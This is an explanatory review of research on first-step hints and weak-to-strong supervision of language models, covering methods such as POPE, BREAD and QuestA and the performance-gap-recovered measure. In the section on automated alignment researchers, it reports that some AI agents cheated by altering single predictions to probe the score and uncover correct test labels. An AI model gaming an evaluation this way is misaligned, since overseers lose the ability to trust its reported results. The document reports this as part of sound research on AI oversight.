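A better test would split several hundred unaided attempts at each problem into two halves. The researchers would use one half to group the problems by how often the receiver solves them, and the other half to measure its unaided accuracy. If a problem were placed in the "never solved" group through bad luck, the second half would still show the receiver's true accuracy on it, and the researchers would not mistake that accuracy for an effect of the hint.

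The receiver would next continue from three kinds of opening, all of the same length and none containing the answer. The first would be the start of a helper's correct solution. The second would be the start of one of the receiver's own correct solutions, if it had any, and the third would only restate the problem. The researchers would also test a version that puts the helper's idea into the prompt as a plain instruction. They would allow the same number of attempts for every version and report the gain separately for each level of problem difficulty.

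If the receiver fails mainly because it starts badly, the gains should fall mostly on problems it sometimes solves, and correct openings it wrote itself should help about as much as the helper's. If the helper supplies missing ideas, the gains should extend to problems the receiver never solved in hundreds of attempts, and should also appear when the opening includes a step that none of those attempts contain. If the receiver tends to disregard unfamiliar text, the plain instruction should work better than the opening, even though both contain the same idea.

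When no hint helps, the researchers could pose the rest of the solution as a separate problem. If the receiver can solve it separately but not as a continuation, it has trouble combining the pieces, as many of Wang and colleagues' models did. If it still fails, it lacks an ability that being given the first step can't supply.

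## Whether the improvement lasts when the hints are withdrawn

A hint given at answer time doesn't change the receiver's parameters, so LLaMA 7B would again answer 136 to the quilt problem if it didn't have GPT-4's first line. The improvement can last only if someone trains the receiver.

Jain and Shridhar tried this in the 2023 version of their paper. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write only the first steps of GSM8K solutions, and then trained it on the remaining steps. It was less accurate than a model fine-tuned on whole solutions. About 40% of the first steps it learned to write were wrong, and Jain and Shridhar suspect that using these in the second stage caused the poor result. This is plausible, because training a model to continue from a wrong step with a correct one that doesn't follow from it teaches the model to disregard what it has just written. For example, if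 a solution starts by counting 34 years of vacations, the correct next line, 11 × 4 = 44, doesn't follow.

Getting 60% of first steps right may not have been an improvement. LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on whole solutions scored 34.19% alone and 47.61% with GPT-4's hints. If a wrong start again leaves a 2% chance of success, these scores imply that about 70% of its own starts were right. This rough estimate suggests that training on first steps separately did not improve them. Hints still added 13 points, so ordinary fine-tuning did not remove the need for them either.

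### Turning eight failures into a training signal

Later methods mostly use reinforcement learning, and have the receiver practise finishing partial solutions instead of imitating them. In GRPO, a common algorithm for this, the model attempts each problem several times. A program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With eight attempts, the advantage of attempt i is

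Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈) / 8.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. (Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.)

If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward is 0 and the average is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model starts from part of a correct solution and two of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Each success then has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, so the model can learn from these attempts.

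A model with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt gets at least one success in only 4% of groups of eight attempts. If a hint raises the chance to 25%, this rises to 90%. Too much help is also useless, because if all eight attempts succeed, their rewards don't differ either. The variation in rewards is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, and is greatest when p is one half. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) therefore adjusts the length of the partial solution during training to keep the success rate near one half.

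The updates usually apply only to the text the model writes itself, so it is trained to continue a solution but not to start one. At test time it has no hint and must write the opening itself. To prepare it, researchers mix hinted and unhinted problems, shorten the hints as training goes on, or do both.

### POPE

Qu and colleagues tested their method, POPE, on 256 of the hard problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. POPE takes its hints from existing correct solutions, such as those written by people. For each problem, the hint was the shortest opening of the solution that had led to a success or, if none had, a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then trained the model on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted versions of the problems.

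The table gives unaided results in per cent. HMMT is a mathematics tournament whose problems were not part of the training.

| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7.42 | 29.06 |
| Reinforcement learning without hints | 13.55 | 32.89 | 31.04 |
| POPE | 15.50 | 42.53 | 37.81 |
| Imitating whole solutions | 2.00 | 12.37 | 24.50 |
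| Imitating hints followed by the model's own correct endings | 5.14 | 24.50 | 30.08 |
| Without hints, plus 1,000 easy problems | 2.24 | 25.12 | 37.03 |
| POPE, plus 1,000 easy problems | 13.98 | 36.42 | 40.45 |

The improvement clearly lasted after the hints were withdrawn, but most of the rise in single-attempt accuracy on the hard problems did not depend on them. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised it by 13 points, and POPE added only 2 more. Training without hints can work on hard problems because the model gets many chances at each one, and one lucky success is enough to start reinforcing a solution. The hints had a larger effect on pass@16, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 16 attempts, which they raised by nearly 10 points.

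Hints mattered far more when the training set also contained 1,000 easy problems. Training without hints gave 2.24% accuracy on the hard problems, compared with 13.98% for POPE. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on problems that already bring rewards, which hinders progress on those that don't. This comparison is probably the more relevant one, since practical training sets usually mix easy and hard problems.

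The hard problems were also the training problems, so the model could have memorised some of their answers. It can't have memorised the answers to HMMT, where POPE's advantage was 6.8 points without the easy problems and 3.4 points with them.

Qu and colleagues explain the transfer as a kind of stitching. Practice with hints teaches the model to finish a problem from a promising partial solution. It then only has to learn to reach such a point without help. Reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so their hinted attempts also give them practice near the beginning of the problem.

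To test this, the researchers changed the hint's accompanying instruction to forbid the model from repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any part of the hint. Performance on hinted problems improved, but pass@32 on unhinted ones fell. The model also reused fewer of the hint's ideas when it worked without hints. Evidently, a model can get better at using hints while learning less that helps it on unhinted problems.

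### How much help to give, and when

Several methods use the same idea with different schedules. BREAD, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), gives a hint only when every unaided attempt fails. It starts with half of a correct solution, often from a stronger model, then lengthens the hint if all attempts still fail and shortens it if all succeed. In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, Nemotron-1.5B, the first half of a solution by DeepSeek-R1 for 100 training steps and the first quarter for another 1,900. *Scaf-GRPO*, by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), instead puts advice from DeepSeek-R1 into the prompt. The advice starts with a relevant concept, then outlines a plan, and gives a concrete calculation only if the model still fails. PrefixRL, by Setlur and colleagues, mostly uses the openings of the rare correct solutions produced by the same model that receives the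 hints.

| Method | Amount of help | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | Shortest opening that led to a success | Hinted and unhinted versions in equal numbers |
| BREAD | Shortest opening found to give mixed results | Only after every unaided attempt fails |
| QuestA | 50% of a solution, then 25% | Hints throughout |
| Scaf-GRPO | Concept, plan or calculation | After the first 15% of training, when every unaided attempt fails |
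| PrefixRL | 40 to 80% of a solution | Three hinted versions for each unhinted one |

Comparing these methods' final scores would be misleading because the researchers trained different models on different problems. Comparisons within each paper mostly favour giving less help. QuestA's average over five mathematics benchmarks was 63.26% when the hints became shorter during training and 60.26% when they stayed at half a solution. Scaf-GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average to 50.9%, compared with 45.2% for ordinary GRPO. When hints were available from the start of training, Scaf-GRPO's average fell by a relative 9.2% to about 46%, only slightly above ordinary GRPO. Zhang, Wu and colleagues attribute this to dependence on hints. Many early failures had simpler causes, such as an unfamiliar answer format, which the model could overcome without help.

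Hints don't have to be withdrawn before training ends. Li, Lin and colleagues added a final stage without hints and found no further gain. Setlur and colleagues trained a model only on hinted problems, and its unaided accuracy still rose, an effect they call back-generalisation. This improvement took longer when all the hints were very long, but it was measurable after 800 steps.

The content of a hint matters as well as its length, because the first steps of a solution may not reach the key idea. This is true in training as well as at answer time. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) compared hints aimed at the bottlenecks in a solution with StepHint, which reveals the first 25% of the steps. Training with the targeted hints gave an average score of 62.6% on six benchmarks, against 58.8% with StepHint.

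### When practice with hints does not carry over

A model that gets very good at finishing partial solutions may still never produce the opening it needs on its own. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, found this with Survo, a puzzle where the solver fills a grid with numbers so that the rows and columns add up to given totals. The model receiving the hints, Qwen3-1.7B, almost never solved the hard puzzles alone. Training it in the style of POPE led to little progress, even though the openings came from correct solutions, so poor hints were not the cause.

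Yang and colleagues made progress when they also trained the receiver to predict the words of the hint as the helper would. It then succeeded in 45.9% of unaided attempts. Qu and colleagues found that imitation does harm, but under different conditions. Their model copied existing solutions in an unfamiliar style, while Yang and colleagues used text from a related model and combined imitation with reinforcement learning.

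The receiver did better still, at 50.7%, when it wrote the first 512 tokens itself and the helper continued from there. Results also improved on two other puzzles, including Minesweeper, where accuracy rose from 14.8% to 19.3%. Minesweeper performance dropped substantially when the helper wrote those first tokens too, so the benefit came from seeing how to continue the receiver's own work. When the helper waited until the receiver had written 2,048 tokens, Minesweeper accuracy was only 12.5%, partly because some attempts ran out of room. Jain and Shridhar found that help at answer time works best at the very first step, but in training it can apparently be better to let the receiver begin and then correct it.

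Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, argue more generally that training on hinted problems rewards a model for doing well with hints, which is not the same as doing well alone. In their experiments with models of 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, methods that ignored this difference did worse than ordinary GRPO without hints. They infer that smaller models are less able to transfer what they practise with hints to problems without them.

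Their correction multiplies the credit for each attempt y at a problem x by

P(y | x) / P(y | x, hint),

the probability of that text without the hint divided by its probability with it. An attempt that the model might well have written alone keeps most of its credit, while one that depends heavily on the hint loses most of it. If the unaided success rate is p and the hinted rate is q, the average weight is p/q for successes and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for failures. With the earlier rates of 0.5% and 25%, these weights are 0.02 and 1.33. The successes almost vanish from the update, and the model learns mainly to avoid its failures.

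The correction raised the average mathematics score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 3.9 points over ordinary GRPO. It also shows a limit of learning from hinted successes. If the model had no chance of solving a problem alone, p would be zero and its hinted successes would be given no weight. Methods without the correction do give credit for such successes, but they rely on the learning to carry over to attempts without hints. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem by training the helper to write hints whose benefits are more likely to transfer.

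### A more reliable skill or a new one

A lasting gain shows that training changed the receiver, but not whether it learned a new skill or came to use an old one more reliably. One test is to compare pass@k before and after training, because a model that solves a problem it had never solved in many attempts may have learned something new. Of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025, Nemotron-1.5B failed 11 in all 32 attempts before QuestA training and 5 afterwards. Luck could explain one or two of these changes, but it would rarely make six problems solvable and none unsolvable.

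The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hints, because the 11 failures come from the model before any of this training. Li, Lin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on hard problems without hints also raised pass@k, but much more slowly, so the hints may mainly have saved time in this case.

Setlur and colleagues started with 1,000 problems that a Llama model had failed in 512 attempts each. The model could still solve them in extremely rare cases, and the hints in the main experiment came from those correct solutions. Training therefore made success common without ideas from a stronger model. Hints from a Qwen model worked about equally well, which suggests that another model's extra knowledge was not essential.

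The training did more than make the model repeat its hints. On one problem, more than half of the hinted versions mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in nearly 90% of its answers to them. As training continued, it used that theorem less and switched to another, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of its answers. Its answers without hints changed in the same way. The second theorem was the better approach, but the model already used it occasionally.

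New problems are a stricter test because the model can't have memorised their answers. On AIME 2025, PrefixRL's lead over other training methods grew from 18 points with eight attempts to 28 points with 64. If training had only made the model repeat solutions it could already find, the lead should have shrunk with more attempts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 37.3% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond after Scaf-GRPO training on mathematics, compared with 32.3% after ordinary GRPO.

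To test BREAD on hard problems, Zhang, Huang and colleagues collected 500 that a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model had failed three times each. They trained on 80% of these and tested on the rest. Accuracy on the test problems rose clearly with BREAD but hardly at all with ordinary GRPO or imitation. Three failures are weak evidence that a problem is hard for the model, but every method used the same problems, so this can't explain why BREAD did better.

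The amount of training needed is another test of whether hints teach a model a new ability or elicit one it already had. *Bits That Count* found that elicitation can take as little as one example, whereas QuestA took 2,000 steps. That is only weak evidence of teaching, because the number of steps is a poor measure of how much a model learns. A reward that only marks an answer right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, and a group of eight failures gives GRPO no training signal. Reinforcement learning could therefore need thousands of attempts to bring out an ability the model already had.

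The distinction between old and new skills may also be too simple for problems with many steps. Zhang, Huang and colleagues consider how a model could learn such problems in training, assuming that steps succeed independently, as in the earlier calculation of what a missing step is worth. With six steps and a 10% chance of getting each one right, the model solves the problem once in a million attempts. Given the first five steps, it succeeds once in ten, which is often enough to learn the last step. It can then be given only the first four and practise the last two, and so on back to the beginning. The model could do each step some of the time before training, but 1,000 unaided attempts at the whole problem would almost certainly all have failed.

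## How a weaker model can supervise a stronger one

Training on partial solutions usually depends on a program that can check the final answer. Weak-to-strong supervision is meant for tasks that nobody can check reliably, where the only supervisor is less capable than the model being trained. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea.

Companies train assistants partly by asking people which of several replies is better, and this works only if people can tell good replies from bad ones. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI give the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether such code was safe to run or did what the user wanted. No such assistant existed yet, so the researchers ran experiments with a weaker model in place of the people and a stronger model in place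 of the assistant.

### The original experiment

The researchers first fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels, for example on whether film reviews are positive or negative. This model, the supervisor, then labels a new set of reviews and gets some of them wrong. Next, the researchers fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels alone. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to estimate how well it could do with perfect supervision. This last score is the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

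PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling. Scores of 88, 89 and 90% also give 0.5, so a PGR is hard to interpret without the underlying accuracies. With a gap of only two points between supervisor and ceiling, a one-point error in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

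Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to a factor of ten million. They tested three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | An added confidence loss |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the gap between the models was small | Supervision in several small steps |
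| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Training first on the text of the replies, without the preferences |

Students outperformed their supervisors on almost every task, but by widely varying amounts. On the language tasks, larger students recovered more of the gap. In chess, larger students recovered less of it under the same supervisor. The researchers therefore trained a slightly larger model on the supervisor's labels, then used that model to label data for the next one up. This helped in chess, but only a little on the language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences. The poor result on preferences is the most worrying, because companies use models that predict preferences to train their assistants.

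The confidence loss gave the largest improvement. Suppose the supervisor labels a review negative, but the student gives a fairly high probability to positive. Ordinary training pulls the student towards the label. The added term rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction, even when it differs from the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, which is unsurprising, since it helps only if the student's prediction is more accurate than the label.

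### Why a student can beat its supervisor

A student's accuracy depends on the pattern of its supervisor's mistakes as well as their number. Suppose a supervisor mislabels a quarter of its film reviews. If the mistakes are random, about three quarters of the labels in any group of similar reviews are right, so the student fits the labels best by giving the right answer every time. With enough data, it could reach 100%. If instead a quarter of the reviews are sarcastic and the supervisor misreads all of those, a student that can recognise sarcasm fits the labels best by repeating every mistake, which leaves it at 75%.

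Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this precise for simple students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. They split the supervisor's error into a part the student can reproduce, e₁, and a part it can't, e₂. If A is the error the student would make even after training on correct labels, then in the simplest case

supervisor's error = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²

student's error = A + ‖e₁‖².

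The student is more accurate than its supervisor if ‖e₂‖², the supervisor's error that the student filters out, is larger than A, the error from the student's own limitations. In one example, the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

A large language model can reproduce almost any pattern of labels if it trains for long enough, so an inability to represent the supervisor's mistakes can't fully explain why a student avoids copying them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the advantages the student has in other theories: greater capacity than the supervisor, stronger or different regularisation (restrictions that discourage complicated fits), or training that stops before the student learns the supervisor's mistakes. On early stopping, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves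 that a small neural network can fit every correctly labelled training example early in training, while its training loss is still high.

In the original experiment, when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often peaked and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping early, at the peak, would have raised the final PGR by about 0.15 on the language tasks and 0.05 on preferences, but finding the peak requires correct labels, which a real supervisor would not have.

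Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suspect that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models from limited data.

### What the student already knows

Burns and colleagues explain their results mainly as elicitation. A large pretrained model has probably already learned what makes a review positive or a piece of code safe, so the supervisor's labels only have to indicate which concept to apply.

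Some of their other results support this. For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks, so the relevant knowledge was easy to bring out. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the correct labels. Training the model on the supervisor's faulty labels made the right answers easier to find in its activations, raising the probes' average accuracy from 72% to 78%. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%.

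This may make the problem look easier than it will be for superhuman systems. Pretraining text contains many human discussions of sentiment and simple science, but it may contain no examples of the judgements people would need to elicit from a superhuman model. But Burns and colleagues got a similar result with an image model pretrained without labels, which clearly outperformed its supervisor, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

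*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the role of pretraining. A 1-billion-parameter model supervised 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, taken from different points in pretraining, in judging which replies were more helpful or harmless. The earliest versions failed to beat the supervisor. Later ones did, and the improvement eventually levelled off. Each model's size and design stayed the same throughout pretraining, so capacity alone can't explain the change.

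However, Yao and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of each frozen model. Such a student can't form new internal features, so it had to rely on features from pretraining. They also found that the student's success closely tracked how well a linear probe could read the relevant concept from the model, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness. This is less informative than it looks, because the probe and the student are both linear classifiers on the same activations and differ mainly in their training labels.

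In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) study a student that does change its internal features. The student is a two-layer network that handles several tasks. For each task, pretraining has narrowed the relevant feature to a small region of the space of possible features, but has not determined its exact direction. They prove that a weak supervisor specialised in one task can lead the student to that direction. The number of training examples this takes grows roughly as s^(3/2), where s is the dimension of the small region, and does not depend on the dimension of the whole space.

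In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and a region of 128, the relevant neurons that started close enough to the right direction reached an alignment of about 0.95 with it, where 1 is perfect. Neurons for another task kept their alignment near 1.0. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task's true labels pulled the other task's neurons towards the new feature. The two methods also used different inputs and transformed the labels differently, so this doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones.

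The theorem explains well how weak labels could select a feature that the student has already partly learned. For Awano and Suzuki, the student surpasses its supervisor by learning the task while keeping other abilities that the supervisor lacks. The theorem doesn't prove that the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor at the task itself, because the supervisor's error limits how precisely the student can find the feature.

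### When the student learns the mistakes

Comparing the two models' answers can reveal whether a student has copied its supervisor's mistakes, even when the student is more accurate overall. Suppose a supervisor is right 70% of the time on a task with two possible answers. A perfect student would agree with it on 70% of the examples. If a student agrees with it on 80%, both models must be wrong on at least 10% of the examples, so the student has copied at least a third of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found agreement above the supervisor's accuracy in many of their experiments. The confidence loss reduced this agreement, mainly by making the student copy fewer mistakes.

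More training on the same kind of labels does not remove this problem. In the theory of Yao and colleagues, the bound on the student's squared distance from the correct solution never falls below

2φ² / μ²,

where φ limits how far the supervisor's errors distort the training signal and μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student towards the solution. Halving the distortion cuts this term to a quarter, but extra training steps leave it unchanged. In their simulations, very long training even moved well-prepared students slowly back towards the supervisor's level.

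Human supervisors could make copying worse. The students in these experiments had little training in predicting a small model's outputs, whereas a model trained on human text is very good at predicting what people will say. If people trained a superhuman model on their own judgements, it might learn to predict those judgements, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their results could be too optimistic for this reason.

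### Supervising written reasoning

A worked solution contains far more information than a label, so a student model has more to learn from it but also more mistakes to copy. In an early test, *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) fine-tuned Llama2-70b on solutions by the much smaller Gemma-2b. The student scored 10.0% on the MATH competition problems, below Gemma-2b's 11.6%.

On GSM8K, where Gemma-2b scored 25.17%, the same training brought the student, Llama2-70b, to only about 29%. The researchers then had Llama2-70b solve the training problems, with four of Gemma-2b's solutions as examples in its prompt, and kept only the problems on which the two models gave the same answer. Fine-tuning on this smaller set raised the student's score to as much as 60.12%. But Llama2-70b already scored 56.48% with the four examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. It could evidently solve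 most of these problems beforehand, and training on all of Gemma-2b's solutions had suppressed that ability.

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results with supervisors that had learned by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. The student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had not had this training. The table gives the student's accuracy on MATH-500, in per cent, with supervisors of two sizes.

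| Training of the student | Supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters | Supervisor with 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| All of the supervisor's solutions | 52.0 | 71.2 |
| Only solutions with correct answers | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, no supervisor | 80.2 | 80.2 |

The larger supervisor scored 59.0%. Yuan and colleagues calculate success in the same way as PGR, using the score of the student trained by reinforcement learning as the ceiling. The best result is therefore (79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0), or 94.34%. Training took about one twenty-fifth as long as reinforcement learning.

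That figure comes from solutions selected with an answer key, which isn't available when nobody can check the work. Trained on all the solutions, the student recovered 57.55% of the gap. This measure can be positive even when training makes the student worse, because it starts from the supervisor's score rather than the student's score before training. With the smaller supervisor, which scored 32.2%, training on unselected solutions lowered the student's score by 8 points, yet the student still recovered 41.25% of the gap.

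Solutions with wrong answers were also useful. When the student trained only on those from the 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor, its average over five benchmarks rose from 30.71% to 43.77%. It reached 45.57% with all the solutions and 50.76% with only the correct ones. A solution with a wrong answer can still contain many sound steps and show how to work through a problem. In one example, the supervisor set out a problem well but made a numerical error. The trained student used a similar structure and got the right answer, writing 984 tokens compared with 307 before training.

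The supervisor's training in reasoning also mattered more than its size. The student scored 71.2% on MATH-500 after learning from the 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor, but 67.2% after learning from a 32-billion-parameter model without the same training. This suggests that the student mostly learned to reason carefully and explicitly, which let it use mathematics it had already learned. Part of the gain may have come simply from giving usable answers more often. Before training, the student scored 14.14% on GPQA's multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%, so it was probably often failing to give a usable answer.

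Imitating a weaker model helps a student less when the student already reasons well. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to match the token probabilities of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The larger model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 56.7% to about 50%, close to the smaller model's 51.3%.

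They did better by transferring only what the smaller model had gained from reinforcement learning. For each token, they compared the smaller model's probabilities before and after that training:

reward = log p_after(token) − log p_before(token).

The reward is positive if reinforcement learning made the token more likely and negative if it made the token less likely. Preferences that the smaller model already had before reinforcement learning cancel out. When the 7-billion-parameter student trained on this reward while writing its own solutions, it reached 63.1%. Qwen3-4B started at 72.5%, far above the same supervisor, and rose to 77.6%. A weaker model can thus provide a useful direction for improvement even when its answers are worse than the student's. However, the direction originally came from a program that checked answers, so this method saves computation but still needs reliable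 checking.

### Handing the problem to AI researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents find better training methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. Their task was to use Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base in judging which of two chat replies was better. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached a PGR (performance gap recovered) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, in which they worked a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

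The comparison between people and AI was uneven because the agents put in far more hours and could invent new methods. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect choosing methods by their results on the test data. Some cheated, for example by changing a single uncertain prediction and checking whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but the scores on other tasks are still better evidence than the 0.97. The best method reached 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics and made the results on code worse.

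*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a technical report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes several of the methods. One, with a PGR of 0.78, first prompts the untrained student to judge which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies. It then estimates where the supervisor is likely to be wrong, corrects those labels and trains the student on the result. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal representations. These methods get good results from a poor supervisor by relying heavily on what the student has already learned.

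Methods that rely on the student's own predictions can fail when those predictions are weak or hard to elicit. The second-best method used the student's predictions from before training, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system, gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers had the model choose between replies with a single token, and its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that a better way of eliciting those preferences would help. Anthropic's announcement describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have been tested at that scale.

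In a later Anthropic study, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training methods to fix failures such as deception and sycophancy in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods within 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the safety benchmarks, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 could test each attempt against those benchmarks, whereas people supervising a superhuman system might have no comparable way to check whether their training had worked.

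## Where first-step hints and weak-to-strong supervision agree and differ

Incomplete first-step hints and unreliable weak labels can both raise a model's performance well above its default level. Burns and colleagues attribute such gains mainly to abilities the model already had. Jain and Shridhar do too, citing evidence that fine-tuning adds new knowledge slowly and mostly improves models in areas they already know.

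Weak supervision can also work without training. Burns and colleagues put five examples, labelled by the weak supervisor, in the strong model's prompt. For the largest models, this worked at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, although fine-tuning with the confidence loss was generally better still. If five labels can do as much as a whole training set, they probably add little knowledge and mainly show the model which of its existing abilities to use. But Burns and colleagues suspect that prompting benefits more than fine-tuning when the tasks resemble pretraining text, as many of theirs probably did.

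### Who helps whom, and how

The five labelled examples describe a task in general, while a first-step hint is about one problem and usually comes from a model that can solve it. The table lists this and other differences between the typical forms of the two methods.

| | First-step hints | Weak-to-strong supervision |
|---|---|---|
| More capable model | Usually the one that gives help | The one that receives help |
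| How the help enters | Text in the model's context | Changes to the model's parameters |
| Help during the test | A new hint for every problem | None |
| Knowledge in the help | May include a step the receiver could not find | Mainly what the task is and roughly which answers are right |
| Effect of a random mistake | Can ruin the problem it belongs to | Can average out over many examples |

Whether help comes from a stronger or a weaker model matters most for the claim about latent capability. When LLaMA2-7B improves after being given GPT-4's first step, that step may contain an idea LLaMA2-7B would never have produced. A supervisor that is worse at the task than its student is less likely to supply missing ideas, and the student is tested without help. A gain from weak supervision is therefore better evidence of latent capability than a gain from hints.

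It still isn't proof, because a model that is less accurate overall can have something to teach. Burns and colleagues trained their weak supervisors on correct labels, so the supervisors passed on some information about the task that the students had not received. Yuan and colleagues' supervisors had learned to write long chains of thought, which their students had not.

Mistakes also have different effects in training and at answer time. Yuan and colleagues' student models improved even when they trained only on solutions with wrong answers, whereas openings from incorrect solutions lowered accuracy in Sun and colleagues' tests. A student trained on thousands of flawed solutions can learn what they have in common, such as a careful layout, while many of their errors differ. At answer time, a receiver continues from only one text, and there may be nothing to offset an error in it.

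Some methods combine features from both columns. *CritICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "weak-to-strong generalization" for helping a stronger model without training it. GPT-4o-mini wrote critiques of wrong solutions from small Qwen models, and a larger Qwen model read up to five of these critiques before answering a new question. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 84.0% on MATH with critiques, compared with 80.5% with five correct worked examples.

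That result came from a version that chose critiques without using the question, so by METR's standard it counts as elicitation rather than a hint about a specific problem. But the experiment doesn't show that weaker models can guide a stronger one by themselves, because the small models supplied only their mistakes and GPT-4o-mini worked out what was wrong.

### Why performance gap recovered does not carry over

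It is tempting to put both methods on one scale by calculating a PGR for hints. LLaMA2-7B scored 10.53% on GSM8K alone and 19.48% with first steps from LLaMA2-70B. In the 2023 paper by Jain and Shridhar, LLaMA2-70B scored 58.90% by itself. A calculation in the style of PGR gives

(19.48 − 10.53) / (58.90 − 10.53) ≈ 0.19.

The 0.19 from the hint calculation measures something different from the PGR of about 0.1 that Burns and colleagues found for predicting people's preferences, though the two values look similar. PGR uses the student's own ceiling as the upper score, while the hint calculation uses the helper's score. A value of 1 in the hint calculation would mean that LLaMA2-7B had caught up with LLaMA2-70B, so 0.19 doesn't measure how much of LLaMA2-7B's own ability the hints brought out.

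The fraction can also rank hints in the wrong order. GPT-4's hints raised LLaMA2-7B's score further, to 23.27%, but GPT-4 solves roughly 90% of the problems itself, so the denominator is larger and the fraction falls to about 0.16.

If the helper is weaker than the receiver, the fraction can be positive even when the hints lower the score. MetaMath 13B, a LLaMA model specialised in mathematics, scored 67.85% alone and 66.79% with hints from LLaMA2-70B. The numerator and denominator are both negative in this case, so the fraction is +0.12.

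Using the receiver's own ceiling as the upper score, instead of the helper's score, would be closer to performance gap recovered (PGR), but Jain and Shridhar did not measure that ceiling. The nearest substitute is LLaMA 7B's score of 34.19% after fine-tuning on GSM8K's training problems. With that as the upper score, LLaMA2-70B's hints close about 38% of the gap.

Even this does not limit performance with hints, because the fine-tuned model itself rose to 45.90% when given LLaMA2-70B's first steps. A model given enough help can score higher than it ever could alone.

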